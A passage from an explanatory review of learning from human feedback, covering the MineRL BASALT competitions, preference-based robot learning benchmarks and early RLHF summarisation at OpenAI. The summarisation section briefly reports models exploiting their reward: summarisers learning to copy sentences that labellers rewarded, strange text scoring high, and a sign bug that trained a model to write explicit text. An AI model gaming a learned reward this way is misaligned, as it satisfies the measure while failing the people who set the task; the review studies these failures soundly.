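| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task, since its other three scores average slightly below zero. The team trained a network on about 82,000 human-labelled images to recognise features such as caves, water, animals and mountains. A hand-written program used the network's output to decide which stage of the task came next. A cloned policy walked the agent to a suitable place, and scripts did the rest. In the cave task, for example, a script ended the attempt once the network detected with high confidence that the agent was in a cave. Despite this scripting, KAIROS also won a separate prize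 for the most human-like behaviour, which judges decided by comparing videos.

Obsidian imitated the recordings with IQ-Learn and used no other human input. The team gave its policy a memory of earlier steps, which helped with swimming, where the agent must repeat one action for a long time. The memory also helped the agent stay near its waterfall and end the attempt instead of wandering off. Obsidian's agents tended to end attempts too early, so the team let them do so only when the policy was confident enough.

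NotYourRL followed the method of Ibarz and colleagues, which starts with imitation and continues with a reward model fitted to comparisons. The team ran out of time to collect comparisons from people, so it generated them with three rules:

1. A clip of a person is better than a clip of the agent.
2. A clip of the agent is better than a clip of random behaviour.
3. A clip from late in an attempt is better than one from early on.

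The reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on its rewards did not visibly change the agent's behaviour. The team submitted the version trained only by imitation.

The 80% figure measures agreement with the three rules, which involved no human judgment of the waterfalls or pens. A reward model could satisfy the first rule by detecting that people move the camera more smoothly than agents do, which wouldn't help an agent get two pigs through a gate. The team similarly suspected that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. It expected comparisons from real people to work better but hadn't tried them. Accurate reward models can also fail when people supply the comparisons, but here the artificial labels are enough to explain the failure.

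Agents performed poorly overall. No team made much progress on the house task, where all ten teams and the baseline scored between −0.12 and 0.18. Even on the cave task, which the organisers intended to be the easiest, the best agents succeeded far less often than people. Judges called about 80% of the comparisons a draw. The three winning teams were well ahead of the others, but so close together that repeating the judging might have changed their order, according to the *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*.

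### 2022: agents that could already play

The organisers of the second competition wanted teams to start from an agent that already had basic Minecraft skills. OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining), a large model trained on videos of people playing the game, could walk around, explore and use tools. Participants were supposed to fine-tune it, or train it further, on the four tasks using human feedback. The new baseline was VPT fine-tuned by behavioural cloning.

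The organisers also released a new set of demonstrations, but they gave two different figures for its size. The retrospective by Milani and colleagues gives over 600 hours, while *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which documents the dataset in detail, gives 361 hours. The second figure is more reliable because it matches both the paper's totals for the separate tasks and the length of the dataset's 26 million frames at 20 frames per second. The larger figure may be a mix-up with the size of the files, 651 gigabytes, but that is only a guess.

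The number of teams rose from 37 to 63. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the videos, and the comparisons included two expert players and an agent that pressed buttons at random. The table shows the two best teams, the reference players, and KAIROS, which had switched to learning from preferences.

| Entry | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
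| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Random | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

(The retrospective's text gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, but the four task scores average 0.73, the figure that both papers print in their tables.)

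GoUp won clearly, but its score was closer to the cloning baseline's than to the weaker human's. UniTeam came second. Its agent used VPT to find the moment in the recordings that most resembled its own situation, then copied what the player did next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps (about six seconds).

KAIROS came closest to what the organisers intended. Its new method combined IQ-Learn with a reward model on top of VPT. People compared videos of the agent's attempts, and the team fitted the reward model to these comparisons with the pairwise formula of Christiano and colleagues. The agent trained on this reward and the demonstrations together, but did no better than the baseline. KABasalt, another team that tried to train a reward model from preferences, scored −0.38.

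This is weak evidence against learning from comparisons, because the rules allowed little human feedback or computation. The organisers retrained the finalists' agents with at most ten hours of human feedback and four days on a single graphics card, for all four tasks together. The judges took about five minutes to compare each pair of videos and answer some extra questions. At that pace, ten hours would yield 120 comparisons, or 30 per task, whereas Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 for each Atari game. Shorter clips would allow more comparisons, but a two-second clip seldom shows whether a house suits its village. KABasalt also had to spend much of its effort getting reinforcement learning to work with VPT at all.

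### How scripts won a competition about learning

GoUp's programmers noticed that in all four tasks, the agent walks around, looks for a target such as a cave or a flat piece of ground, and then does something there. They used machine learning for the walking and looking, and ordinary code for most of the rest.

A version of VPT, fine-tuned on the cave recordings, moved the agent around. So that the agent could recognise its targets, the team hand-labelled images from the organisers' recordings: 10,000 for caves and holes, 4,000 for animals, 10,000 for flat ground and 1,750 for mountain tops. A control program switched between the components. When the agent detected what appeared to be flat ground, a script moved it about and checked how the picture changed. The script could also dig or place blocks to level the site. Further scripts then built the pillars, walls and door in a fixed sequence,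 using straight lines in the image to keep the agent facing the right way.

BASALT's designers chose tasks for which they expected a reward function to be hard to write, but GoUp did not need one. A reward function has to give a sensible score to everything an agent might build, including houses its author never imagined, while a script only has to repeat the steps for building one acceptable house. GoUp's programmers knew what a house looks like, so they wrote those steps down. People specified the goal through code and labelled images, so the agent never had to infer it from anyone's reactions to its behaviour.

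Shah and colleagues foresaw that teams might write code for particular tasks. They hoped that counting all four tasks towards the final score would favour general methods, but four tasks were few enough for teams to script. A high BASALT score therefore shows that an agent does these tasks comparatively well, but it is weak evidence of how much the agent learned from people.

On BASALT's four known tasks, with limited feedback, learning from feedback did not beat the alternatives, which include hiring a few competent programmers. One could see this as a finding rather than a flaw, because the 2021 organisers said that any method of solving the tasks would count as progress, and learning from feedback is useful in practice only where it beats the alternatives. The argument for learning is stronger when there are too many tasks to script or when nobody knows in advance what the user will ask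 for, but BASALT tested neither condition.

Milani and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between the competition's purpose and its leaderboard. Strict rules about methods would have required constant policing, so they allowed any method and offered separate prizes for interesting research. Advisers awarded these to UniTeam, KABasalt and KAIROS. GoUp won the $7,000 first prize for performance.

### What the judges noticed

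*BEDD* contains 3,049 comparisons in which judges picked a winner, gave a written reason and answered more specific questions. The 65 judges had all passed a short test of their Minecraft knowledge. For the waterfall task, they said whether each player had made a waterfall and whether the player was looking at it at the end. They also said which player had moved more efficiently, chosen the better location, taken the better picture and seemed more human.

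GoUp came closest to the human players in how often it made a waterfall. It did badly on every other question about the task, including those about the location and the picture. This fits its design. It had a detector for mountain tops, so it could find somewhere high to empty its bucket, but the descriptions of its method mention nothing that would assess a view. A test that checked only whether the agent had made a waterfall would have missed the "beautiful" and "scenic" parts of the task.

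In the cave task, GoUp looked in sensible places but often failed to find a cave. Milani and colleagues suggest that its cave detector was the weak point. A judge's overall verdict would have shown only that GoUp lost, not which part of the task it failed at.

They also recommend checking the random agent's scores, because judges who answer sensibly should rate it poorly on everything except harm. An agent that achieves nothing is unlikely to damage a village, so the instruction not to harm the village tests an agent only if the agent can also build something.

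No learned agent outperformed the two humans on any question. The size of the gap is harder to determine on the more difficult tasks because the judges called 44% of those comparisons a draw, compared with 28% for caves and 31% for waterfalls. The organisers collected extra answers for pens and houses to get a stable ranking.

The organisers spent $14,849 on these detailed judgments, or nearly $5 for every comparison they kept. Christiano and colleagues had estimated that comparing two short Atari clips would cost less than one cent. At the organisers' rate, the 5,500 judgments a training method might need for one task would cost around $27,000. *BEDD* proposes that researchers train programs to imitate the judges for quick checks during development, but its benchmark rules require human judges for the final evaluation, with TrueSkill ratings based on their verdicts.

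### Mirror: learning from videos without recorded actions

The most recent attempt at the four tasks comes from Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*. Their system, Mirror, separates knowing what a good player would do from knowing which buttons to press. It works in a loop:

1. A large video model generates about a second and a half of video showing what a skilled player would see next.
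2. A smaller network guesses which key presses and mouse movements would make this happen. The agent carries them out, with some random variation.
3. The network then trains on what really happened, by learning to predict the action from the change on the screen.
4. The video model makes a new plan from wherever the agent has ended up.

The third step lets the network learn from failures. If the plan shows the agent turning left, but the agent presses a key that makes it jump, the network learns which key makes it jump. The random variation in the second step helps the agent discover actions it has never performed. If the plan calls for breaking a block and the agent can't yet do it, the video model keeps generating plans to break it until a random action happens to work. The network can then learn from that one success.

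Ryu and colleagues first trained the video model on about 2,900 hours of ordinary Minecraft play, then fine-tuned it on the BASALT recordings for each task. The agent has no reward function and gets its goal from these recordings. The network that chooses the buttons isn't given the task or the buttons the human players pressed. It learned the controls from scratch in five hours of play.

The table gives success rates on the 11 test worlds from the 2022 competition. The second column shows results for a version of Mirror whose smaller network learned from recorded human actions instead of its own practice.

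| Task | Mirror | Mirror, recorded actions | Cloned VPT | UniTeam | KAIROS | GoUp | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 91% | 27% | 64% | 27% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

The paper's abstract claims that Mirror outperforms methods with hand-engineered knowledge of the tasks, but the table supports this only for caves. Mirror and GoUp tie on waterfalls, and GoUp is ahead on pens and houses, where Mirror never succeeded. Across the four tasks, GoUp's success rate averages 45% and Mirror's averages 30%. The main text claims only that Mirror beats every method without hand-written rules, which is true for caves and waterfalls.

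The percentages are rough because they come from so few worlds. Mirror's 82% on caves is 9 worlds out of 11, and GoUp's 36% is 4. Even so, Mirror's waterfalls are an advance for learned behaviour, because none of the other learning methods in the comparison, including several newer Minecraft agents that follow written instructions, made one that counted. The scripted GoUp also sometimes emptied its bucket and then froze under the water, while Mirror swam out, as the players in the recordings do.

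For these figures, Ryu and colleagues deliberately replaced the human judging that *BEDD* requires with objective criteria, which they considered fairer. An agent succeeds at the cave task by entering a cave or a ravine. It succeeds at the waterfall task if it has emptied a bucket and the waterfall is in view when it ends the attempt or runs out of time. They state no criteria for pens or houses. They quote the waterfall task as an example of a goal that is hard to specify and underline its words about beauty, but their criteria don't assess how the waterfall looks or the angle it is seen from.

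The substitution seems harmless for caves, where taste hardly matters. UniTeam ranks above GoUp, and GoUp above KAIROS and the cloned agent, as they did with the 2022 judges. The substitution is less reliable for houses. GoUp's success rate of 91% is close to the humans' 100%, but the judges gave its houses a score of 1.11 and the humans' houses 2.34 and 2.28. The scripts reliably built something that counted as a house, but people still clearly preferred the human-built ones.

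Mirror and GoUp had equal success rates on waterfalls, but they could still differ in the same way. Mirror learned from videos of people trying to make something attractive, so it may have picked up some of their taste in locations and views, which GoUp's scripts lacked. Judges could test this by answering *BEDD*'s questions about the location and the picture.

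## Do the later benchmarks test learning from real people?

The later benchmarks mostly don't test learning from real people. Few researchers can pay people nearly $5 per comparison, as BASALT's organisers did, every time they change an algorithm. So after 2017, researchers working on simulated robots cut the number of answers an agent needs and got most of those answers from programs. This makes progress easier to measure, but a high score may be poor evidence of how well an agent learns from people. On some tasks, agents can score well without any feedback.

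### Getting more out of each answer

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, tackled two sources of waste in the 2017 method. One was the opening questions. An untrained robot moves at random, so a person who compares two clips of it has little to choose between. PEBBLE lets the robot explore before anyone answers a question. In this phase, the agent gets a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

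$$r_{\text{explore}}(s_t) = \ln \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s_t$ among those in the agent's stored experience. Making the distance between them ten times larger raises the reward by about 2.3. The agent learns to move in many different ways, which gives the teacher more distinct behaviours to compare.

The agent's practice was also wasteful. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that could cope with a changing reward, but these train on fresh experience and then discard it. Off-policy algorithms store old experience and reuse it, which takes far less practice, but the stored rewards go out of date. For example, an early reward model might give a robot a reward of 1 for lunging forward and falling over, then give the same step −1 after training on more answers. An agent that still trained on the old record would keep learning that the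 lunge was good.

PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. This takes computing time but no human time, and each new answer immediately changes what the agent learns from all its past behaviour.

Lee and colleagues used human feedback to teach a simulated Hopper robot to do a backflip in 50 queries, compared with about 900 in a 2017 experiment. The comparison is loose because the two experiments differed in other ways and neither gave the backflip a score. People also taught a simulated walker to use both legs after 200 queries, when it had previously earned top scores from a handwritten reward by walking on one.

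Two recent systems need no human comparisons. In one of them, *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads each attempt as a series of numbers, and a vision-language model looks at selected frames. Each model answers several times, and a set of weighted rules combines the answers. The models get the goal from a brief description of the task.

In *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) compute the preference labels from a few expert demonstrations. Their program scores how far the robot has got through the stages of a demonstration and labels the clip with the larger gain as preferred. For example, it ranks a clip that goes from 0.2 to 0.5 above one that goes from 0.7 to 0.8. These labels can't express a preference that the demonstrations don't show, such as one for gentler handling than the expert's.

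### Teachers made of code

*B-Pref* relies on simulated teachers for their speed and because researchers can't look up the reward that a real person has in mind, but it also criticises earlier studies for testing on teachers that never err. It therefore supplies six teachers, five of them with one departure each from the perfect one:

| Teacher | How it compares two clips |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with more true reward |
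| Stochastic | Chooses by the pairwise formula with $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips earn too little |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

The stochastic teacher errs mainly on close calls. It picks the better clip 62% of the time when that clip is better by half a unit, and more than 99% of the time when it is better by 5 units. The mistake teacher errs equally often on easy and hard pairs. Its error rate is at the top of the 5% to 10% range that Ibarz and colleagues measured in people.

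The short-sighted teacher multiplies the reward at step $t$ of an $H$-step clip by $0.9^{H-t}$. Suppose the first of two 20-step clips earns 5 units at its first step and nothing afterwards, and the second earns 1 unit at its last step. The first clip's reward shrinks to $5 \times 0.9^{19} \approx 0.68$ while the second's stays at 1, so the teacher prefers the second clip. Asking more questions won't average this error out, because the teacher makes it every time.

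*B-Pref* tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PEBBLE did better in most of the tests. Both methods began with the same kind of exploration, so its lead probably comes from reusing old experience. Both did fairly well when the labels were correct but often badly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. On the four-legged robot, teachers that skipped poor pairs or called ties were more useful than the oracle. Forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips may teach the reward model a distinction that doesn't matter.

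These algorithms make no allowance for random answers, whereas Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. This may be one reason wrong labels hurt the algorithms so much, though the experiment doesn't test it.

Later researchers reused these simulated teachers. *RIME* (2024), a method designed to withstand wrong labels, uses the definitions of all but the stochastic one. The teachers are a better test than an oracle, but each starts from the true reward and distorts it. The people who taught Atari agents sometimes had goals of their own, but none of these programs does. The programs also read the reward directly from the simulator, while a person has to judge from a video.

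### What changes when people answer

The largest effort to replace the programs with people is Uni-RLHF, a labelling platform and collection of data that Yuan, Hao and colleagues published in 2024. Crowdworkers judged recorded behaviour from more than 30 tasks. Agents trained on their answers were competitive with agents trained on carefully designed rewards.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, got a less encouraging result with crowd-sourced answers, which they credit to Yuan and colleagues. They studied how to choose the most informative questions using only 60 answers beyond an initial 8. Their method keeps a running estimate of how uncertain the reward model is, and they compared it with four other methods on 12 tasks, including running, mazes and twirling a pen with a robotic hand.

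With a simulated teacher that got roughly 5% to 15% of answers wrong, three of the five methods did significantly better when they chose informative questions than when they chose at random. The new method was not one of the three, although it predicted answers as well as or better than the other methods. With the crowdworkers' answers, no method predicted the choices well, and none did better by choosing informative questions than by choosing at random.

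Zhou and Biyik suspect that no single reward model could fit all the crowdworkers because they wanted different things. That is plausible, but careless answers or confusing clips could have had the same effect, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Researchers already had trouble showing that clever question selection helps. This result suggests that even where it helps with a simulated teacher, it may not help with real people.

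The two findings seem to conflict, since people's answers are very hard to predict, yet agents trained on them do nearly as well as agents with a proper reward. Part of the explanation may be that Zhou and Biyik deliberately used very few answers. But in their experiments with simulated teachers, too, reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted answers led to policies of similar quality, so the accuracy of the reward model may not matter much on these tasks.

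### Tasks that agents can learn from the wrong reward

All of these experiments with crowdworkers' answers used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying actions itself. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Shin, Dragan and Brown checked whether common datasets of this kind are suitable for testing learned rewards. They replaced the true reward with trivial ones, such as the same number at every step. Agents still did well on many of the datasets, so those datasets can't be used to test whether a reward learned from people is any good.

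Li, Misra and colleagues went further the same year in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. On many benchmark datasets, their agents learned to behave well and safely when the reward was zero everywhere, or even when it was the true reward with its sign reversed.

Their explanation has two parts. An offline agent can't try an action to see what happens, so the algorithms pessimistically assume that anything missing from the recordings is bad. The recordings also often come from agents or people who were already fairly competent. Together, these give the agent a strong reason to stay close to competent behaviour, whatever the reward.

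Suppose all the recorded drivers keep moving along the road, and the reversed reward subtracts 1 point for every second of progress. Driving for another five seconds scores −5. Stopping would avoid that penalty, but no recording contains a stop, so the algorithm pessimistically estimates the score for stopping at −10. The agent therefore keeps driving, as it would have learned to do with the true reward.

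With implicit Q-learning, the offline algorithm that Zhou and Biyik used, the effect of a zero reward follows from the mathematics. The algorithm imitates each recorded action with a weight of

$$w(s,a) = \exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $A$ is again the advantage of an action and $\tau$ sets how strongly the algorithm favours better ones. If every reward is zero, no action has an advantage over any other, so every weight is $\exp(0) = 1$. The algorithm then imitates all the recordings equally, which is behavioural cloning. If the recordings are good, the clone may be too.

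Agents that do practise can learn the goal from the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls, as the Hopper robot with a fixed reward did. If a robot that falls lasts 50 steps and one that stays up lasts 1,000, a constant reward of 1 per step gives totals of 50 and 1,000, so the agent learns to stay upright even though the reward contains no information about posture. A constant reward of −1 gives totals of −50 and −1,000, so the agent does better by falling at once.

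When a robot learns from comparisons, the answers don't fix the zero point of its rewards. If episodes can end early, the zero point researchers choose when rescaling the rewards may therefore determine whether the robot tries to stay up. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the early endings.

Episodes that end early can also bias a fixed dataset. A robot that falls after 50 steps contributes 50 examples, while one that stays up contributes 1,000, so an agent that gives every step equal weight will mostly imitate the robot that stayed up.

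### A control experiment with an empty reward

The same control can reveal both problems. Researchers retrain the agent with a constant reward and change nothing else. If it still scores about as well as an agent trained with the true reward, scores on the task can't measure what the feedback contributed. Researchers should try 1, 0 and −1 as the constant, because 0 can hide a leak from early endings that 1 would expose. They can then make every episode the same length to measure how much of the score came from the endings.

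The control also changes how one should read a good result. *B-Pref* divides the score of the agent that learned from comparisons by the score of an agent trained on the true reward. A more informative figure is

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{learned} - \text{constant}}{\text{true} - \text{constant}}$$

Suppose an agent with the true reward scores 100 and one with the learned reward scores 97, a simple ratio of 97%. How much the feedback helped depends on how well an agent does with a constant reward, which carries no information. If that agent scores 20, the feedback closed 96% of the gap between its score and 100. If it scores 90, the feedback closed only 70% of the gap, and if it scores 98, the agent with the learned reward did worse than the one with the constant reward.

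Like Shin and colleagues, Zhou and Biyik trained agents on every task with the true reward and with a reward of zero. On most tasks, the other agents scored between these two. They note that when a dataset contains only expert demonstrations, the reward has little effect on what offline algorithms learn, while purely random behaviour is usually too poor to learn from. A dataset that mixes good and bad behaviour is therefore a better test.

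These problems affect the walking tasks in *B-Pref* less, because the agents practise and an episode lasts for a fixed time even if the robot falls. But PEBBLE should also be compared with an agent that explores in the same way and never receives an answer, because PEBBLE's agent has already learned to move during the exploration phase.

### Richer feedback in 2026

Some researchers have recently tried to learn more from each judgment instead of asking for fewer judgments. For example, one robot might try to move a piece of toast to a plate with a spatula but drop it, while another delivers it safely but handles it with its gripper. A person who has to say which attempt is better overall must weigh cleanliness against success, and their answer doesn't show how they did so.

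Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people state a separate preference for each quality they care about and name the qualities in ordinary words, such as "speed" or "hygiene". The reward model takes a quality's name as input and scores the attempt on that quality, using the usual pairwise formula. The policy then trains on recorded attempts labelled with their scores. When the robot runs, the user can ask for high scores on the qualities that matter to them.

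People gave the feedback, and each method was tested 20 times per task on a physical robot arm. The table gives success rates.

| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation, with the robot's successes added | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
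| Overall preference, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform preferences | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

On the toast task, the freeform method used 1,477 answers about 295 pairs of videos. With additional pairs, the overall-preference method got 1,492 answers, one per pair, but still succeeded only 10% of the time, so the number of answers doesn't explain the freeform method's advantage. Each freeform answer also took less time, because people could give several answers after watching a pair once.

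The cube task favors the freeform method because the robot has to put the cube in whichever of three bowls the user names, and an overall preference doesn't specify which bowl. Without that task, the freeform method still has a large lead, averaging 73% to its closest rival's 40%.

It's less clear how much people's freedom to write their own criteria contributed. According to the appendix, the researchers fixed the list of qualities in advance for every task except the toast. Yet elsewhere the paper credits that freedom for a shift in the feedback on folding shorts, one of the tasks with a fixed list. The results are stronger evidence for asking about several qualities than for letting people invent them. Three of the paper's authors worked on collecting the preferences, so the experiment is also weak evidence about how well untrained users would do.

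In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had human annotators compare 350 pairs of routes in a simple off-road driving simulator and tick reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They trained a reward model to predict both the choices and the reasons. This model supplied only part of the reward, and the rest was a handwritten reward for reaching the goal without a collision.

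Three annotators then judged the trained agents' routes without knowing which agent had produced them. When the learned reward had the larger of two weights, they favoured the agent trained on choices alone 23% of the time and the one trained on choices and reasons 67% of the time. An agent whose reward model used a penalty for large or rapidly changing rewards instead of reasons was favoured 82% of the time, and one whose model used both was favoured 80% of the time. On this task, reasons helped a reward model that lacked the penalty, but the penalty, a standard technique, helped at least as much and required nothing extra from the annotators.

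*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses the possibility that users want different things. Its system sorts users into a few groups with similar tastes and trains one policy for each group, so a manufacturer would have to validate perhaps three policies instead of thirty. The system alternates between fitting a reward model to each group's answers and moving each user to the group whose model best explains theirs.

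All 30 users in the experiments were scripts. Each script rates a clip on three features, multiplies the ratings by its own weights and labels the clip good if the total exceeds 0.5. For example, a clip of a walking robot might score 0.4 for saving energy, 0.8 for posture and 0.5 for a regular gait. A user with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gets a total of 0.53 and labels it good, while one with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gets 0.45 and labels it bad. The researchers then added errors modelled on those in *B-Pref*, which changed 16% or 28% of the answers.

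With 50 or 100 answers per user, sorting users into three or five groups generally served them better than using one policy for everybody or a separate one for each user. A separate policy had too few answers to learn from, and a shared one had to fit conflicting answers. This supports the method for users who differ only in how they weigh the same three features. Real users may care about something other than these features or change their minds, and Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work. Sorting users into groups also doesn't settle what a robot should do when people who disagree have to share it.

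## What happened when the same method was used to train text summarisers?

Summarisation has no true reward from which to build a simulated teacher, so researchers had to hire human teachers. The nearest thing to a built-in score is ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) compared ROUGE scores with human labellers' preferences between pairs of summaries. When both summaries came from a model that had only imitated human-written ones, labellers preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. This fell to about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from a model trained on human feedback.

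Summarising a short text is in most ways a typical bounded task. The text takes a minute or two to read, and a person who has read it can usually tell whether a summary is good. From 2019, OpenAI used this task to apply learning from comparisons, previously used in simulators, to language.

### What changes when the agent writes text

The policy is now a language model. Its observation is the text to summarise plus whatever it has written so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word). A complete summary replaces the clip, and the reward model scores each summary once, at the end, instead of giving a reward at every step.

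The starting point matters more for summarisers than for Atari agents. An Atari agent begins by pressing buttons at random, but a language model has already trained on a huge amount of text and writes fluently, so labellers don't have to teach it English. The language model can also lose that fluency, because the reward model was trained only on judgments of fairly normal text and may give high scores to strange text that the language model learns to produce.

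To prevent this, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $y$ is the summary, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes this summary, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model would have written it. The penalty grows as the model in training becomes more likely to write a summary that the starting model would rarely have written, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

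Suppose $\lambda = 0.05$ and the trained model is 1,000 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain summary. The penalty is $0.05 \times \ln 1000 \approx 0.35$. Under the usual pairwise formula, a labeller has a 59% chance of preferring a summary whose reward is 0.35 higher than another's, so a modest improvement can offset the penalty for a large change in probability.

Ziegler and colleagues also give the policy that would maximise this objective:

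$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Suppose the starting model writes a dull summary (reward 0) 90% of the time and a good one (reward 1) 10% of the time. The best policy writes the good one 23% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, 45% with $\lambda = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% with $\lambda = 0.1$. A weak penalty therefore makes the policy follow the reward model almost completely, which works well only if the reward model is accurate.

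The penalty also keeps the model's output varied. In two of the 2019 tasks, it was part of the goal. Labellers picked the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive continuation of a passage from a book, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In a test without the penalty, the model produced strings of repeated words such as "easily" and "instantly". With it, 5,000 human choices were enough to train a model whose continuations labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

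A bug reversed the sign of the reward, while the penalty still favoured natural language. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

### The summarisers that copied

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers from Scale AI chose the best of four summaries, which spread the effort of reading each text over more options. The largest runs used 60,000 of these choices, about eleven times as many as the 2017 experiments collected for an Atari game.

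The table shows how often labellers preferred the trained model to each alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 96% | 91% |
| Model that imitated human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model beat human writers 96% of the time, but the last row shows why this is less impressive than it looks. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the text, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, and labellers liked the text's opening sentences even better than the model's summaries. What it copied did vary with the text. It reused the first three words of a Reddit post in 28% of its summaries, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi". The original model also avoided greetings, so this isn't evidence of a sophisticated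 reward.

The instructions help explain the copying. They told labellers to rate summaries lower for including information that wasn't in the text, but they didn't mention copying. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. The copying model's summaries were accurate for 26 of the Reddit posts and 29 of the news articles, compared with 6 of each for the original model. Copying was the easiest way to be accurate, so the labels reinforced it.

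Ziegler and colleagues thought this explanation was incomplete, since it doesn't account for labellers preferring copied sentences to summaries written by people. They suspected that some labellers were checking for copying instead of quality. Verifying a paraphrase means rereading the text, while a copied sentence takes little time to spot. Labels had to come in quickly while the model was training, which made such shortcuts hard to catch.

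The agreement figures are consistent with this. For Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same best option 61% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. A researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time, while two labellers agreed 46% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 46% for researchers and labellers, but its detailed table lists that figure for pairs of labellers.) The labellers seem to have shared a standard slightly different from the researchers', but the margins of error are wide, so I wouldn't put much weight on the gap between 38% and 46%.

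Continuing to collect labels during training seemed to help. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting model 64% of the time to one trained on the same number of labels for the original model's output. But they preferred the model with 60,000 labels to one with 30,000 only 40% of the time, so differences of this size may be noise.

### Supervising the labellers

Stiennon and colleagues tried the method again with larger models and managed their labellers much more closely. They hired them by the hour, trained them on examples with explanations, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest. Before seeing the post or comparing two summaries, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. The researchers also switched from collecting labels during training to collecting them in large batches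 between rounds. After each batch, they fitted the reward model and then trained the policy.

The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries and took labellers thousands of hours. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Each comparison had two options, so chance agreement was 50%. Researchers who discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time, so many of the disagreements probably came from details someone had overlooked.

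The stated goal was to write summaries that the researchers would judge to be as good as possible, with labellers judging on their behalf. As with the simulated robots, the experiment tests how well people can pass on a standard they have been given.

By that standard, the method worked. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback did better than both. Its summaries tended to be longer, which labellers liked, but after a correction for length they were still preferred about 65% of the time.

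These human summaries were written by Reddit users for their own posts, not by professionals, so beating them is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers also didn't have labellers spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries for a model to imitate, because it would have cost too much. The result therefore shows that feedback improved the model, but not that comparisons were the best use of the labellers' time.

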